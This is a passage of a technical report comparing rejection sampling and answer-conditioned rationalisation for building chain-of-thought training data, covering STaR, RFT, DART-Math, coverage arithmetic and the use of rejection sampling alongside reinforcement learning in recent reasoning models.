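# Rejection sampling and answer-conditioned rationalisation: two ways to build reasoning data from a model's own solutions

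## The two ways of turning a model's solutions into training data

Rejection sampling and answer-conditioned rationalisation both use a model to write worked solutions for training a language model. In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem, usually several times, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the correct answer. In answer-conditioned rationalisation, the prompt includes the correct answer, and the model writes reasoning that leads to it.

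The methods exist because worked reasoning is much harder to collect than answers. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, paid crowd workers 33 cents per question for 12,247 multiple-choice questions, each with a verified correct choice but no explanation of why it is right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did pay people to write out solutions, to 8,500 school maths problems. But hand annotation is expensive, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR*, and nobody can do it for every interesting kind of problem. Generating solutions from a template is cheaper, but someone must already have a general method for the task. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, and Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for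 Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, still start from the premise that question-answer pairs are abundant and derivations are scarce.

Reinforcement learning also needs only final answers, since it rewards a model for each correct one. However, Korman notes that the model must keep generating new attempts throughout training, and many of them provide no training signal. A file of written solutions takes computing time to generate only once, and anyone can reuse it.

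### Terms and notation

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling means drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how varied the draws are. The model gives each token *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and the chance of drawing it is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at *T* = 1, the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, so repeated attempts at a problem come out the same. Cobbe and colleagues therefore used a temperature of 0 when a model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

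The question is *x*, and its known correct answer is *y*. A model, called the generator, writes a rationale *z* before giving its final answer *ŷ*, which may differ from *y*. The rationale is the model's written reasoning, also called a chain of thought or trace. An answer checker decides whether *ŷ* is correct, for instance by comparing two numbers or running a program against a set of tests, but does not check *z*.

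Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Here, each example has the question *x* as its input and *z* followed by *y* as its target. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss −log *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*), which makes the target more probable given the question. The model being fine-tuned is called the student. If the student and the generator are the same model, the procedure is a form of self-distillation, which means training a model on its own outputs.

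### One problem, both methods

The word problem in the table below is slightly reworded from an appendix by Cobbe and colleagues. The two attempts in the middle column are real ones by 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abridged from the same appendix. The prompts and the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| | Rejection sampling | Answer-conditioned rationalisation |
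|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars. Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How many dollars does Jeff get? Reason step by step, then give the answer. | The same question, followed by: The correct answer is 80. Write the reasoning that leads to it. |
| Output | Attempt A: Let Brad get *b*. Jeff gets 4*b*. Then *b* + 4*b* = 100, so 5*b* = 100 and *b* = 20. Answer: 80. Attempt B: Let Brad get *b*. Jeff gets 4*b*. Then 5*b* = 100, so *b* = 25, and Jeff gets 25 × 4 = 100. Answer: 100. | If Jeff gets 80 dollars, Brad gets the remaining 20. Since 80 is four times 20, the split is right. Answer: 80. |
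| Answer checker | Accepts A, rejects B | Accepts |
| Training pair | Input: the question alone. Target: attempt A. | Input: the question alone. Target: the justification. |

Attempt A never writes out the last multiplication, 4 × 20, and passes anyway, because the checker looks only at the 80.

The bottom row matters most because it shows that the training input no longer includes the sentence containing the answer. That sentence has to be removed because the student will later face questions whose answers nobody has supplied. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this same arrangement in a controlled comparison. One prompt contains only the problem, while the other adds the answer and asks for reasoning that arrives at it. Both sets of solutions go through the same correctness filter,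 and the inputs are identical at training time. In the invented example, fine-tuning on the right-hand pair makes the student more likely to begin with "If Jeff gets 80 dollars". The generator could copy that 80 from its prompt, but the student's prompt doesn't contain it.

The invented justification is deliberately awkward. A generator with the answer in its prompt could also write the algebra of attempt A word for word, making the two training pairs indistinguishable. The wording of the hint can also vary. Zelikman and colleagues write the word CORRECT beside the right option in multiple-choice questions, and place the sum before the working in addition problems. They acknowledge that a suitable hint may be hard to devise in other settings.

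### What each method needs

Rejection sampling needs a checker, and it needs the generator to succeed at least occasionally. Let *a* be the acceptance rate of a problem: the probability that one answer-blind attempt, meaning one by a generator without the answer in its prompt, passes the checker. Then *k* independent attempts yield at least one usable rationale with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

With an acceptance rate of one half, four attempts produce at least one kept rationale about 94% of the time. With a rate of one in a hundred, four attempts succeed about 4% of the time, and a hundred attempts succeed only 63% of the time. With a rate of zero, no number of attempts will succeed. Coverage is the share of training problems with at least one kept rationale, and its expected value is the average of these success probabilities over all the problems.

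The choice of *k* varies a lot between papers. *LightReasoner* (2025) gives the base model one attempt at each training problem. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sample up to 100 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. They also tighten the filter by discarding any solution whose arithmetic fails a check in Python.

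Rationalisation needs only the answer, so the generator can write a rationale for every problem. Korman stresses that this includes problems the generator never solves unaided, for which rejection sampling yields no training data. A checker is optional, but Zelikman and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use one because a generator given the answer 80 can still conclude with 100. Rationalisation can also be used for essays and advice, which have no mechanical checker, because a reference answer can still go into the prompt. Peng and colleagues do this with queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, using a model-written response to each query as the reference answer.

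The answer that rationalisation needs can be harder to supply than the check that rejection sampling needs. In programming, rejection sampling needs only a set of tests, which can accept a solution unlike any that the person who wrote them had in mind. A rationalisation prompt would have to include a complete working program, which is what Lee and colleagues had to supply when they extended their comparison to code.

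Because the two methods have different needs, they can be combined. The generator first attempts every problem without seeing the answer, and rationalisation is then used only on the problems where those attempts failed. STaR introduced this combination in 2022, and this report calls it rescue.

The methods also draw from different distributions. Answer-blind attempts come from *p*(*z* | *x*), and the checker removes some of them. With the answer in the prompt, rationales come from another distribution, say *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), and nothing guarantees that the rationales it favours are ones the generator would have written unaided. (TRICE, a training method from 2023, treats the rationale as a hidden variable and supplies the probability account of what both methods try to sample.)

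### Soundness, faithfulness and usefulness

A rationale can be good in several senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another when comparing the two methods.

A solution's reasoning is sound if each step follows from the question and the steps before it. An answer checker does not test this. Someone could solve the problem of Jeff and Brad by multiplying 4 by 5, subtracting the result from 100 and answering 80. Nothing in the problem justifies the 5, but the checker would accept the solution because the final answer is correct. A solution with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning is a false positive. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that they would get some false positives by labelling solutions by final answer alone. To catch them, somebody has to read the steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, saw no simple way to automate that reading,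 even for competition problems whose final answers a program can check, so they collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The justification in the right-hand column of the table is sound, since 80 and 20 make 100 and 80 is four times 20. But it is a post-hoc rationale, one that justifies an answer already fixed, because the prompt supplied the 80. Peng and colleagues observe that such reasoning need not look any worse, so careful reading will not reliably expose it. An error does not prove that reasoning is unfaithful, either. Attempt B wrongly divides 100 by 5 to get 25, but it may still be an accurate record of how the model got to 100. Answer-blind generation does not guarantee faithfulness, since a model could choose a multiple-choice option by loose association and then write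 a plausible justification for it.

A rationale is useful if fine-tuning on it raises the student's accuracy on new problems, with no answer in the prompt. Only an experiment can settle whether it does, and there are decent reasons to expect either result from rationalisation. Zelikman and colleagues argue that rationalisation adds difficult problems to the training set that would otherwise be missing. Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both point to a mismatch between the student, which will have to reason from *x* alone, and the generator, which also had *y* and could leave out the search a solver would need to find it. A sound rationale could therefore be poor training data. A flawed one might still teach the student something, if only a layout. Lightman and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their generator on solutions filtered by final answer solely to teach it to put each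 line of reasoning on its own line.

Most of the experiments on the two methods measure usefulness, and a gain there settles nothing about faithfulness.

### The benchmarks

The usual measure of usefulness is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Five of them recur:

- GSM8K: the 8,500 grade-school word problems of Cobbe and colleagues, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
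- MATH-500: 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty, by the description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
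- CommonsenseQA: the everyday questions of Talmor and colleagues, with five options each.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 difficult science questions by subject experts, with four options each.

A checker's approval is stronger evidence of real reasoning when the answer format makes guessing harder. A random guess passes one time in five on CommonsenseQA, one in four on GPQA-Diamond and one in a thousand on AIME. A correct AIME answer is therefore fair evidence that some real derivation lies behind it, while a correct choice among CommonsenseQA's five options is much weaker evidence.

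## STaR, the 2022 method that used both

In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which combined attempts made without seeing the answer with answer-conditioned rationalisation. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples of written reasoning. Most later methods kept the attempts made without the answer but dropped the rationalisation.

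Zelikman and colleagues credit earlier work for the idea of showing the model the answer. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to explain the correct answers to CommonsenseQA questions, then trained GPT, an early OpenAI model, to write similar explanations. Their main set-up, called reasoning, gave GPT only the question and its options, and a separate classifier received GPT's explanation before picking an option. In another, called rationalisation, they included the answer in GPT's prompt. They didn't consider the resulting explanations commonsense reasoning, but thought they might make a model's choice easier to interpret.

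Zelikman and colleagues took over the name and the trick but used them for something else: the rationalised text became an example of how to solve the question. They also needed far less human writing. Rajani and colleagues had collected an explanation for every training question, 7,610 of them in the first version of their dataset. (Their crowd workers saw the correct answer before writing, so even the human explanations were post-hoc.)

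### The loop

One round of STaR goes as follows.

1. **Attempt.** The model reads a few worked examples and then a question, and writes a rationale and an answer. It decodes greedily (at a temperature of 0), so each question gets one attempt per round.
2. **Filter.** Rationales that pass the answer checker go into the training set.
3. **Rescue.** For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. The checker discards any that still end in a wrong answer.
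4. **Delete the hint.** Each surviving rationale joins the training set next to the question without its hint.
5. **Retrain.** Fine-tuning on the combined set starts from the original pretrained model, not from the previous round's model. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting.
6. **Repeat.** The newly trained model makes the next round's attempts, and the loop runs until accuracy stops rising.

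The worked examples in the rescue prompt also include hints. In one, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The rationale below it, which reasons from where grocery items go before checkout to the cart, is the same one used in the answer-blind prompt. The model therefore has to imitate reasoning that follows a marked answer but reads as if no answer had been marked.

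Without the rescue step, the loop stalls. Greedy decoding gives the same output each time, so retrying a failed question with the same model is pointless. The question can enter the training set only if training on other questions happens to make the model able to solve it. Once a round adds no new questions, the next training set is much like the last and the model stops improving. The questions still left out are the hard ones, from which the model could learn the most.

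### The filter as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues also relate the filter to reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to maximise the expected number of questions the model gets right:

*J* = Σᵢ E[**1**(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ)]

The term **1**(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) equals 1 if the answer to question *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the attempts the model might sample. Each question's term is therefore its acceptance rate. To increase *J*, training should follow its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise *J* fastest. The gradient of a probability *p* is *p* times the gradient of log *p*, which gives

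∇*J* = Σᵢ E[**1**(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*z*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)]

The factor ∇ log *p* is the direction ordinary fine-tuning would take to make a sampled solution more probable. The indicator multiplies it by 1 for a correct answer and by 0 for a wrong one. Discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the rest therefore estimates this gradient, known in reinforcement learning as a policy gradient. The estimate is rough because STaR decodes greedily instead of sampling and takes many training steps on the same batch of solutions. The formula also explains the stall, since a question whose attempts all fail contributes zero to the estimate.

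Rescued rationales fit the formula less neatly because they come from the hinted distribution *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), while the gradient averages over what the model writes unaided. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating them as an off-policy estimate, which uses samples from one distribution to learn about another. The usual correction would weight each sample by its probability under the unaided model divided by its probability under the hinted one. STaR applies no such weights, so a rationale the model would almost never write on its own counts as much as a typical one. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) described STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables.

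### The experiments

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on arithmetic, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K.

In the arithmetic task, the model added two numbers of one to five digits and wrote out its working in a fixed layout, with one line per pair of digits and the carry noted. With only worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After one round with rescue, it got 32% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, against 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums with no working. With rescue, the model improved at several lengths at once, whereas without it the model stayed poor at sums of *n* digits until it was good at *n* − 1. When the team added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths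 it had never trained on.

The results on the other two tasks are below. The "questions used" columns give the share of training questions whose solutions went into fine-tuning.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | about 0% | 3.1% | about 0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
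| STaR without rescue | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with rescue | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

On both tasks, training on the model's own filtered solutions beat training on all the answers without any reasoning, even though it used fewer questions. The 72.5% on CommonsenseQA nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. That 72.5% was the best result on the development set, the questions used to monitor progress. The score on the harder, withheld test set was 64.9%.

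### What rescue contributed

Rescue raised the CommonsenseQA score by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 development questions. But the run with rescue also trained on 17 percentage points more of the questions. Half of that increase, 8.5 points, came from rationalised solutions and the other half from extra answer-blind ones. The gain could therefore have come from the justifications themselves, the harder questions they brought in or the larger dataset. Zelikman and colleagues ranked the harder questions first and the larger dataset second, but their comparison can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require training two models on the same questions, one with answer-blind solutions and the other with rationalised ones.

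A model trained only on rationalised solutions scored 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, just above the 68.8% for one trained only on answer-blind solutions. The rationalised solutions were therefore clearly usable as training data on that benchmark, but the two training sets were not restricted to the same questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

The gain from rescue also depended on whether the team kept the worked examples in the input during fine-tuning. The runs in the table kept them, and rescue added 3.7 points. When the team left them out, the model scored 60.9% without rescue and 69.9% with it, a gain of 9.0 points.

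On GSM8K, rationalisation improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test problems. That is less than one standard error, and the run with rationalisation also trained for ten more rounds. Rationalised solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37 of 7,473, even though the model was still failing more than 70% of the training problems unaided and all of those were candidates for rationalisation. Evidently GPT-J seldom reached the right number even with that number in its prompt. On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the model reached the right answer with the hint on about two in five of the questions it had failed.

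Rationalisation looked best on arithmetic, but arithmetic is an unusually favourable case. The layout of the working is fixed, so there is essentially one correct way to fill it in, and a rationalised solution that passes the checker is probably the same text that a competent unaided model would have written. The question and answer also supply nearly all the digits in the working, so the model mainly has to find the carries. In a word problem or a commonsense question, many different texts can lead to the right answer, and some of them are bad arguments. The two arithmetic runs also followed different training schedules. The run with rationalisation began with 300 training steps, while the run without it began with fewer, because that much early training without rationalisation made GPT-J overfit to one-digit sums.

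### Right answers with poor reasons

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues collect CommonsenseQA rationales that reach the correct answer through poor reasoning. They call the most important pattern "question implies answer". When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote: "Learning about science would increase knowledge. Therefore, the answer is increased knowledge (c)." This only restates the chosen option as a fact. The same two sentences would work just as well for "appreciation of nature", another of the options.

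Rationalised solutions often had this shape too. Zelikman and colleagues looked at a random sample that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning. They thought some of it was closer to template-matching than to reasoning, because the model had just failed those questions. But they judged the sample to be about as good as the rationales GPT-J wrote at the same stage without seeing the answer. If they were right, the hint mostly let more weak rationales through the filter, rather than making GPT-J's writing worse.

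Another failure can only happen with a hint. In some runs, the training data included a few examples with the hint left in, to preserve the model's ability to rationalise. The model seems to have learned that the marked option is always the final answer, whatever the reasoning before it. One question asks where Billy was while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the marked answer is the train station. The model generated reasoning that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station". This output passes an answer check, and fine-tuning on it trains the student to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

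On GSM8K, the model also reached some right answers by accident. It had typically made mistakes when its solution used far fewer steps than the human one. Some of these short solutions were valid, though. For example, the model correctly solved a seven-step problem about a delivery van in one step by ignoring irrelevant details.

In a small study of rationale quality, 20 crowd workers ranked explanations of the same correct answers. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those from GPT-J without STaR training than below them, and they preferred STaR's to the human explanations from Rajani and colleagues by a wider margin. The second result is weak evidence of quality, because many of those human explanations were careless. For example, one explained why fungus grows in caves with a remark about rivers flowing through valleys. The STaR model in this study was trained without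 rationalisation, so the rankings provide no evidence about rationalised solutions.

### Guessing and temperature

Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR works badly on questions whose answers are easy to guess, such as yes-or-no decisions. They call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a five-option question or picks at random. GPT-J's starting accuracy of 36.6% on CommonsenseQA would mean that it knew about 21% of the answers and guessed another 16% correctly. More than two-fifths of the rationales in the first training set would then accompany a lucky guess. If the questions had only two options and the model knew just as many answers, the share would be about two-thirds. Real models don't guess uniformly, so these figures are only illustrative. The filter still helped on CommonsenseQA, where fine-tuning on unfiltered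 rationales reached only 42.1% in early trials.

The starting model must also be good enough to produce some real solutions. GPT-2, a smaller and older model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) likewise found that no STaR-style method improved the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, although such methods did work on Qwen 2.5, which is the same size but had stronger mathematical training.

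Zelikman and colleagues also advised against replacing rescue with sampling several varied attempts at each failed question in the hope that one passes. When they tried this at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, more attempts reached the correct answer, but more of them did so through incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without rescue. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense and learning stalled. Sampling is also slow, since ten attempts take about ten times as long as one, while a rescue takes a single extra attempt. The harm may not be general, because in a further run on CommonsenseQA at a temperature of 0.5, the model reached 72.0%, barely below the main result.

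### What later methods kept

Despite this advice, later methods mostly chose sampling over rationalisation. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a method called ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models on competition maths and programming. They kept STaR's filter, its repeated rounds and its restart from the original model, but they sampled many solutions per problem and never showed the model the answer. In preliminary experiments, they had found that rationalisation substantially increased the number of false positives.

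So each team rejected the other's technique for the same reason, and neither published the false-positive rates needed to settle the question. Both may be right about their own models. GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K problems before training, and if a model that weak is sampled repeatedly, many of its correct answers are likely to be accidental. A stronger model is more likely to find a real solution in its extra attempts, so rationalisation has less to add.

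Researchers also disagree about whether to restart from the original model each round. Zelikman and colleagues got 72.5% on CommonsenseQA with restarts and 70.6% when they carried the model over between rounds. Across Koh and colleagues' experiments, carrying the model over instead raised STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. Singh and colleagues preferred restarts because the restarted model did much better on tasks it had not trained on, while accuracy on the training task was about the same either way.

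Later work kept rationalisation mainly for tasks outside mathematics. Koh and colleagues used it on four benchmarks of science, commonsense, causal and language questions, but not on two maths benchmarks, because it "meaningfully degrades performance" there. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that adding rationalised solutions lowered one model's MATH-500 score by 4.0 points. Most of the STaR successors that Koh and colleagues review draw more samples and use no rationalisation.

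The meaning of "STaR" has changed accordingly. Koh and colleagues use it as a synonym for "rejection-sampling fine-tuning", so they count DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two prominent reasoning models of early 2025, as having a STaR stage in their training.

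## Keeping correct samples at scale: RFT and DART-Math

STaR made one attempt at each problem per round. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues sampled up to a hundred solutions per problem and never showed the generator the answer. They called this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

The RFT team first fine-tuned several LLaMA models, an open family from Meta, on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K and their human-written solutions. Each fine-tuned model then sampled new solutions to the same problems. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, then removed duplicates by keeping one solution per distinct list of equations. Order counted, so a solution containing 3 + 4 = 7 differed from one containing 4 + 3 = 7, because the team wanted the student model to learn that such steps can be swapped. Finally, they added the remaining solutions to the human ones and fine-tuned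 the original pretrained model on the combined set.

Every problem already had a human solution, so RFT in this form could only add other ways of solving the same problems, whereas STaR's later rounds brought new problems into the training set.

### Distinct solutions

The results on GSM8K, with 100 samples per problem, depended on the size of the model.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 33B |
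|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, human solutions only | 35.9% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy, RFT | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per problem | 53.3 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per problem | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 2.78 |

The 33-billion-parameter model generated the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve its performance. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to the training problems and repeatedly producing much the same solutions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered its correct solutions to 82.4 per problem but raised the distinct ones to 4.77.

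They concluded that the number of distinct solutions matters, not the number of correct ones. Two further experiments support this. When they kept duplicates, the training set was much larger, but the models did no better, and three of the four did worse. When they pooled the samples of the four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the average rose to 12.84 distinct solutions per problem, and LLaMA 7B trained on the pool reached 49.3%. The second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the pool also gave the 7B model solutions written by stronger models. But the 33B model improved too, to 57.9%, on a pool made up mostly of solutions by weaker models, which is hard to explain except by variety.

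Additional samples add less and less variety. For LLaMA 7B, going from 50 samples per problem to 100 raised the average number of distinct solutions only from 3.94 to 5.25. Three samples per problem were enough for a gain of about 2 points. A 65B model did not improve even with the pooled data.

The method used little compute at this scale. Sampling 100 solutions per problem from a 7B model took about 10 GPU-hours on an Nvidia A100, and training on the pooled data took another 9, compared with 82,000 for pretraining.

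### The arithmetic of coverage

The method looks better on GSM8K than it would on harder datasets, because even LLaMA 7B solved GSM8K's training problems on more than half of its attempts. On harder datasets, the same number of attempts per problem produces far more correct solutions for some problems than for others. With an acceptance rate of *a*, *k* attempts produce at least one kept solution with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, and *ka* kept solutions on average. Collecting *m* correct solutions takes an average of *m*/*a* attempts.

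| Acceptance rate | Coverage, 10 attempts | Coverage, 100 attempts | Expected solutions from 100 attempts | Attempts needed for 40 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 90 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 99.4% | 5 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.1 | 40,000 |

Two separate problems are visible here. One is missing coverage: at an acceptance rate of 0.001, even a hundred attempts usually produce nothing. The other is imbalance. A problem with an acceptance rate of 0.9 supplies 18 times as many solutions as one with a rate of 0.05. If a training set starts with equal numbers of both kinds, the harder kind ends up with one kept solution in 19. More attempts cure the first problem eventually, but the factor of 18 is the same at every *k*. (Removing duplicates softens it, since the easy problem's 90 solutions will include many repeats.)

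Putting a model's average accuracy into the coverage formula is also a mistake, because it overestimates coverage when problems vary in difficulty. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a 7B generator, fine-tuned on rejection-sampled solutions, on 441 hard geometry problems. Its first attempts were right 25.7% of the time. If every problem had that acceptance rate, 16 attempts would cover 99% of them, but the measured coverage was 68.9%. Coverage rises steeply with the acceptance rate *a* when *a* is small and then flattens, so the coverage gained on easy problems doesn't make up for the coverage lost on hard ones.

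In practice, acceptance rates tend to cluster near 0% and 100%. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to a large set of maths problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model solved about 40% of the problems on almost every attempt and about 18% on almost none. Sampling every problem equally uses many attempts on the first group, which needs few.

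### DART-Math

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular training set written by GPT-3.5. Part of MetaMathQA consists of new solutions to the training problems of MATH. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels has the most problems, but it supplied only 10.5% of the samples in that part, and 51.1% of its problems had no new solution.

The team suspected that attempts were the bottleneck, not ability. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model trained for mathematics, solved 90% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in about a hundred attempts, and more than 99% with enough attempts. So they let the number of attempts depend on the problem, in two ways:

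- **Uniform** keeps sampling each problem until it has 40 correct solutions.
- **Prop2Diff** sets a target proportional to the problem's difficulty, measured as the share of the generator's attempts that fail. The hardest problems get 192 correct solutions, and every problem gets at least one.

Both schemes cap the number of attempts, so that sampling does not continue indefinitely on an impossible or mislabelled problem. Prop2Diff reverses the bias toward easy problems by collecting more solutions for harder ones. A problem with an acceptance rate of 0.9 would get about 19 solutions, while one with a rate of 0.05 would get about 182, which would take about 3,600 attempts.

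Each scheme produced about 590,000 examples from the GSM8K and MATH training problems. For comparison, Tong and colleagues built a set of the same size using the same generator and the same number of attempts at each problem. They fine-tuned four student models on each set.

| Student | MATH, equal attempts | MATH, Uniform | MATH, Prop2Diff | Average gain over six benchmarks, Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
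| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% | 4.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 1.1 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 0.8 points |

The gain of nearly 7 points on MATH appeared only in the two smaller general-purpose students. Tong and colleagues think the other two had already learned most of what they could from these problems during pretraining. If so, they would need new problems rather than more solutions to the old ones. DeepSeekMath-7B passed 50% on MATH with a few thousand training examples and gained 3 more points as the set grew to nearly a million. Prop2Diff also lowered every student's GSM8K score by about a point, presumably because easy problems made up a smaller share of the training set.

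Tong and colleagues took the ordinary set, built with equal attempts per problem, and made sure that every hard problem had at least one solution. This did little for accuracy on MATH. Guaranteeing one solution to each easy problem raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points when the training set was small. The student apparently needs many solutions to each hard problem, not just one. This may also limit answer-conditioned rationalisation, since STaR's version adds at most one rationale per failed problem in each round.

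Sampling took about 150 million attempts, or 160 days of computing on one A100. Tong and colleagues point out that this only has to be done once, since anyone can reuse the data, and that their 7B generator is cheap to run compared with GPT-4. They may also have sampled more than they needed to. About 5 million attempts would have filled the Uniform quota for 90% of problems, and a little over 15 million would have done the same for Prop2Diff. Most of the 150 million therefore seems to have gone on the remaining problems, where the few samples that pass are also the most likely to have reached the right answer by accident. The comparison fixes the size of the training set, not the sampling budget, so it shows that the harder mixture is better data but not that it is the best use of a given amount of computing.

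Later work has looked for sampling schedules that need less compute. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes 2 attempts at every problem, 10 more at those still unsolved and 100 more at those that remain. By the formulas above, a problem with an acceptance rate of 0.9 would use about 2 attempts on average. One with a rate of 0.05 would use about 65 and would be solved 99.7% of the time. At a rate of 0.001, all 112 attempts would fail about nine times in ten.

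### Rejection sampling alongside reinforcement learning

Since 2025, the most prominent reasoning models have relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but their training still includes rejection sampling. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model of that name. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next, it carried out rejection sampling and another round of fine-tuning, on reasoning and general data together, followed by a second stage of reinforcement learning.

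The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's rejection-sampling stage used about 800,000 examples, drawn from the model when its first round of reinforcement learning had nearly converged. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports roughly 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, which DeepSeek added to improve abilities such as writing and role-play. According to the textbook, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow the same recipe.

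In STaR, the filter had to improve a weak model using the few solutions it got right. Here, reinforcement learning has already raised the acceptance rates, and the filter turns the improved model's output into a fixed dataset that developers can mix with other data and reuse. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which outperformed the standard instruction-tuned versions of those models. Smaller projects still use the filter by itself. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones as the way many methods build their reasoning data.

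How much does reinforcement learning add to the filter? In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly. Their version of rejection sampling, RAFT, runs continuously: at each step, the current model makes four attempts at each of 1,024 problems, and the training uses only the correct ones. The main rival was GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, which also learns from failures. GRPO gives attempt *i* in a group of attempts at one problem the weight

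*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, here 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If one attempt in four is correct, it gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so training makes the first more probable and the others less. If all four fail, every weight is zero. GRPO therefore learns nothing from a problem the model never solves, just like rejection sampling.

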